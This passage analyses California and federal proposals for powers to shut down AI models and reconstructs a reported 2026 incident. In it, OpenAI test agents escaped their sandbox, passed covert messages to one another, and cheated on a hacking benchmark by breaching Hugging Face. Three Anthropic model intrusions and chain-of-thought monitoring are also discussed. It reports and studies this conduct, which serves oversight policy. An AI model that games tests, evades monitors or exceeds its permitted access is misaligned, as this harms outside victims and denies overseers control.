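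Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, is leaving the Legislature. Voters have elected him to Congress, where he has promised to introduce AI safety legislation. The president would probably veto federal bills that create a similar shutdown power, although Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, saw signs that large majorities in both parties support "kill switches".

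Timing may matter as much as votes. A law that California passes in the ordinary way in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Wiblin thinks AI systems could be doing essentially all the work of developing their successors as early as summer 2027. Even if that forecast is a year or two too early, a delay of more than a year is long for an emergency power.

Legislators could instead pass an urgency statute, which takes effect the day the governor signs it but needs votes from two-thirds of the members of each house. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, but a few dissenters could demand weaker rules in return for their votes. California's constitution also forbids an urgency statute from creating an office or changing the duties of one. Opponents could argue that giving an existing official the power to shut down AI models changes that official's duties,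 so drafters would have to choose the official carefully.

A bill in a special session would need only a simple majority to pass. The governor must call the session, and legislators may then pass laws only on the subjects he names. Those laws take effect about three months after the session ends, so if it ended on 28 February, officials could have the shutdown power by the end of May. Newsom raised the possibility of a session in September, CalMatters reported. AVERI urged him after the report came out to call one or use his existing powers, but did not say which powers it meant. The governor can declare a state of emergency over cyberterrorism, but that term is hard to apply to an AI agent that attacks a company without human direction.

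Wiblin expects that Becerra will be the one to decide whether to call a special session. Without one, a committee normally cannot take up a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, so a bill introduced on 7 December would have to wait until 7 January.

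## How each design would have handled the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and Hugging Face have since published a timeline detailed enough to work out what each proposed design would have achieved.

### From the first warnings to the shutdown

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI uses such tests to find out how dangerous a model can be, so it had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. Most of the agents behind the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. None was supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers elsewhere. Most of the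 tasks they discussed with one another were among the 198, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved.

The trouble had begun two months earlier, in May, when agents in training runs discovered that they could leave one another messages on an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May, some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity late that month. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents probing OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the probing to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test.

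A week later, the agents used the software service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, rebuilt it, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents had been working together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed warnings and failed to act on them.

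Agents were back on the internet by just after midnight on 8 July (times are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California). On 10 July, one found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left publicly exposed, and it shared them with the other agents. The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, then spread through those systems over the weekend. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions from 9 July to 14:14 on Monday 13 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted less than 58 hours.

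In that time the agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached five customer datasets and an internal database, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models or software it distributes. The published accounts mention no injuries.

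Hugging Face detected the attack with its own AI-assisted monitoring and drove the agents out. The exact date of detection is unclear. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dated it to "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection at about 11 July. Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public about the attack without knowing whose model was responsible. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.

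Hugging Face could remove the agents from its servers but could not switch them off. Agents continued to attack OpenAI's internal network until 19 July, when an alert at 12:03 led OpenAI's staff to investigate. They began stopping the test at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted the company and linked the agents to the breach. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had missed.

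### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases among 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The third model stopped after identifying its target as real. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left a connection open. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all its cyber tests that day, notified the testing company and the victims on 27 July and went public on 30 July.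 The two victims it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. For up to three months, nobody could have used any power to stop these models, because nobody knew about the break-ins.

### What OpenAI changed

Before the breach, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software examines a model's written reasoning and its actions for signs of misbehaviour. This covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the attack began. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reported that inadequate monitoring is part of the state's case against the company. OpenAI has since made the monitoring compulsory whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or reinforcement learning.

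The monitors are meant to alert security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being detected. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the page, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters. If the 30-minute rule had applied to that alert, responders would have had to pause the test by 12:33, more than two hours before the secrets were stolen, according to OpenAI's timeline.

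OpenAI is also developing tools to halt a given kind of test across the company, and software to end a test automatically if nobody responds when paged. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. In early September, people still decided whether to shut down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Automatic shutdown suits internal tests, where a false alarm wastes only some time and computing power.

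OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A pause half an hour after that page would have prevented the breach, but perhaps not an earlier one on 9 July, when an agent took over a test application run by another company's customer.

The estimate is plausible but may overstate how well the monitoring works. OpenAI refined its monitoring techniques using lessons from this incident, so they might do less well on an unfamiliar one. These agents were also unusually easy to monitor. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then considered going ahead anyway to achieve its goal. The monitors would have more trouble with a model that did not write down such reasoning.

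### The three designs compared

This comparison assumes that each design was law and had its evaluators in place by May 2026. The events are documented, but how each design would have handled them is inferred.

| | OpenAI's mandatory mechanisms | Anthropic's court-ordered suspension | November report's state order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have known | OpenAI staff, who saw signs in late May and on 27 June (documented) | An evaluator, if it saw the same signs (inferred) | An evaluator, and state officials through an incident report (inferred) |
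| When someone could first have used the power | 27 June, or late May for a training run (inferred) | Probably after 20 July, with proof of a real attack (inferred) | Possibly 7 July, but only if OpenAI's repairs were plainly inadequate (inferred) |
| What it would have stopped | The whole breach, if staff had used the mechanisms and not restarted too soon (inferred) | Not the breach, but perhaps an unsafe restart afterwards (inferred) | The breach, if officials had blocked the restart on 7 July; otherwise only later use of the model (inferred) |

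### OpenAI's mechanisms

OpenAI already had ways to stop its agents and used them on 19 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that OpenAI had also paused another unreleased model that escaped from a test and posted to GitHub. A law that only required OpenAI to build such mechanisms would therefore have made little difference, although a rehearsal might have shown how slowly they worked.

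The duty to use them could have made a difference on 27 June. The responders had established that the alert was real, so OpenAI's present rule for severe alerts would have required them to pause the test. The law would have required the same only if the agents' activity counted as a threat. Probing their developer's own network should count, but the on-call staff evidently did not consider it dangerous enough to stop the test, and OpenAI's proposal would still leave that judgement to the company. The alert might not have prompted a technical assessment, because OpenAI did not yet see a serious risk.

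Staff could have acted even earlier by halting a training run in late May. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during a run that helped produce the research model, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. Stopping then might have kept the model from learning some of the habits it showed in July. But at that point, no one had seen more than an agent leaving messages and going online without permission. If a company abandoned a large training run whenever an agent behaved oddly, it would rarely finish one. Pausing the run for a day to investigate would have been more realistic.

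The events of early July also show that a shutdown law should cover restarts. OpenAI interrupted its cyber tests after the service failed, but it restarted them within two days, before it understood what the agents had been doing, and the agents were online again almost immediately. The law should say what a developer must establish before restarting and who must agree. OpenAI has promised to clarify internally who can approve a restart, but press accounts of its October letter do not mention a legal requirement.

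### Anthropic's court order

An evaluator with the access that Anthropic proposes could have seen the alert on 27 June and perhaps understood it better than the on-call staff did. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour, but only after the breach. Even with a good evaluator in place, the attorney general would have struggled to persuade a judge in June that agents misbehaving inside a test posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The evaluator would probably have achieved more by urging the responders in person to stop the test.

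Even if the attorney general had learned of the intrusion when it began, at 9:38 p.m. California time on Friday, the ordinary procedure would have been a day too late. He could have notified OpenAI by 10 a.m. on Monday and appeared before a judge on Tuesday 14 July, but the agents' last recorded action came at 7:14 a.m. on Monday. He could have asked a judge to act over the weekend, on shorter notice, but he would still have had to show that agents stealing test answers were about to cause a catastrophe.

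By 20 July the attorney general would have had much better evidence, but OpenAI was already shutting the model down. OpenAI decides for itself when each piece of suspended research may resume, and a judge could still have required an evaluator to agree first. But a model whose weights are locked away hardly poses an imminent risk, so the attorney general might have had to wait until OpenAI was about to restart it.

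Any such order would need to cover internal use, because the main model was never on the market. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to order a general-purpose model withdrawn from the EU market, The Next Web noted, but withdrawal would not have affected this model. The federal Frontier Act, which two House members introduced shortly after the breach, would let the government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of frontier models that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Its scope and threshold are nearly the same as those in Anthropic's October letter, so federal officials would have had the same trouble proving their case in June.

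Anthropic's design would rely on its circuit breaker to stop a weekend attack. The breaker could have cut off the agents as fast as OpenAI's mechanisms if monitoring had detected them. But Anthropic's own incidents show that it lacked adequate monitoring on its cyber tests too. It acknowledged that watching the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

### The state order

A state official could have acted without waiting for a hearing, but only after learning what was happening. If OpenAI had treated the 27 June alert as a loss of control, the recommended 48-hour deadline for incident reports would have required it to tell the state by 29 June, 12 days before Hugging Face lost any data. But staff who saw no need to stop the test would probably not have reported the alert.

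They would have been more likely to report that somebody or something had gained administrator control of an internal service, which they discovered on 5 July. The report would have been due on 7 July, the day the tests resumed. An official who read it in time could have asked why agents had taken over the service and whether they could do so again. Those questions might have delayed the restart and prevented the breach.

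An emergency order would have been harder to justify. The state could intervene only if OpenAI had failed to deal with the danger, and OpenAI had just rebuilt the service and blocked the routes it knew about. This would have looked competent to an official without deep technical knowledge. An evaluator with continuous access might have pointed out that nobody had investigated the agents' messages, which would have given the state better grounds to insist on a delay.

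The power would have been useless during the weekend of the attack. Hugging Face knew about the attack but did not know that OpenAI was running the agents, and OpenAI did not know the attack was happening. Al Bayan's version of the recommendations also covers a developer that is unable to act, which might include one that is unaware of the problem. But an official who had heard only from Hugging Face would not have known which developer to send the order to.

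The state could have helped by comparing reports. Hugging Face's investigation found the address of OpenAI's software service, and both companies had found the same outside account that the agents used for storage. If one office had received OpenAI's report of 7 July and the information that Hugging Face gave to law enforcement, it might have connected the two several days before 20 July. OpenAI could then have stopped its agents before they took control of its computing cluster on 19 July. This would require the Office of Emergency Services to collect reports from victims as well as developers, and to have staff who can read them quickly.

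Once OpenAI knew of the breach, a state order could have covered every use of the research model at once, whereas OpenAI took until 25 July to stop them all. But officials would probably have let OpenAI finish, because it was already shutting the model down. The tested shutdown plan that the report recommends would have been more useful, because a rehearsal could have revealed in advance that OpenAI did not know where every version of the model was running.

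### A hypothetical developer that keeps the model running

Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening in the Hugging Face breach, they stopped their agents without being ordered to. The breach is therefore a stronger argument for fast technical stops than for giving an outsider the power to order a stop. That power matters more when a developer understands the danger and carries on.

One reason to take that possibility seriously is the Future of Life Institute's finding, reported by KQED, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. Another is that outsiders may struggle to find out what a developer knows. The Next Web reported that OpenAI declined to give two members of Congress the logs of the July incident.

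On Monday 20 July, a hypothetical developer has just traced an attack on another company to one of its own internal models. The model also writes much of the developer's code, and a rival is about to release a better model. Executives decide to keep using the model under closer supervision. An evaluator working inside the company has seen the logs and believes the supervision will fail.

Under OpenAI's proposal, the company would have a working shutdown mechanism and a legal duty to use it, but its executives would argue that closer supervision was an adequate response. Unless legislators had authorized an injunction, the attorney general could only seek a penalty while the model kept running.

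Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would report to the attorney general on Monday. If the attorney general checked the evidence on Tuesday and notified the company by 10 a.m. on Wednesday, a judge could suspend internal use on Thursday. He would still have to show that the next attack could be catastrophic, but this time he could point to a real attack and to executives who had decided to risk another.

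The state could act faster. An official who received the evaluator's findings on Monday could issue an order on Tuesday, on the grounds that there was a serious risk of losing control of the model and the company had refused to stop. The official would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked, which might mean cutting the model off from tools and outside networks while letting employees use it as a chatbot.

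In this example, the state order would arrive about two days before the court's. Two days is most of the time between the agents' first theft of Hugging Face's data and their last recorded action. If the model attacked again on Tuesday night, the earlier order would matter a great deal. Otherwise, waiting for the court would do little harm and would give a judge a chance to catch a mistake by the evaluator before the company had to stop its work.

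Without the evaluator, officials might not have learned of the danger in time to use either power. Executives who had convinced themselves that the model was under control would not think they had a catastrophic risk to report.
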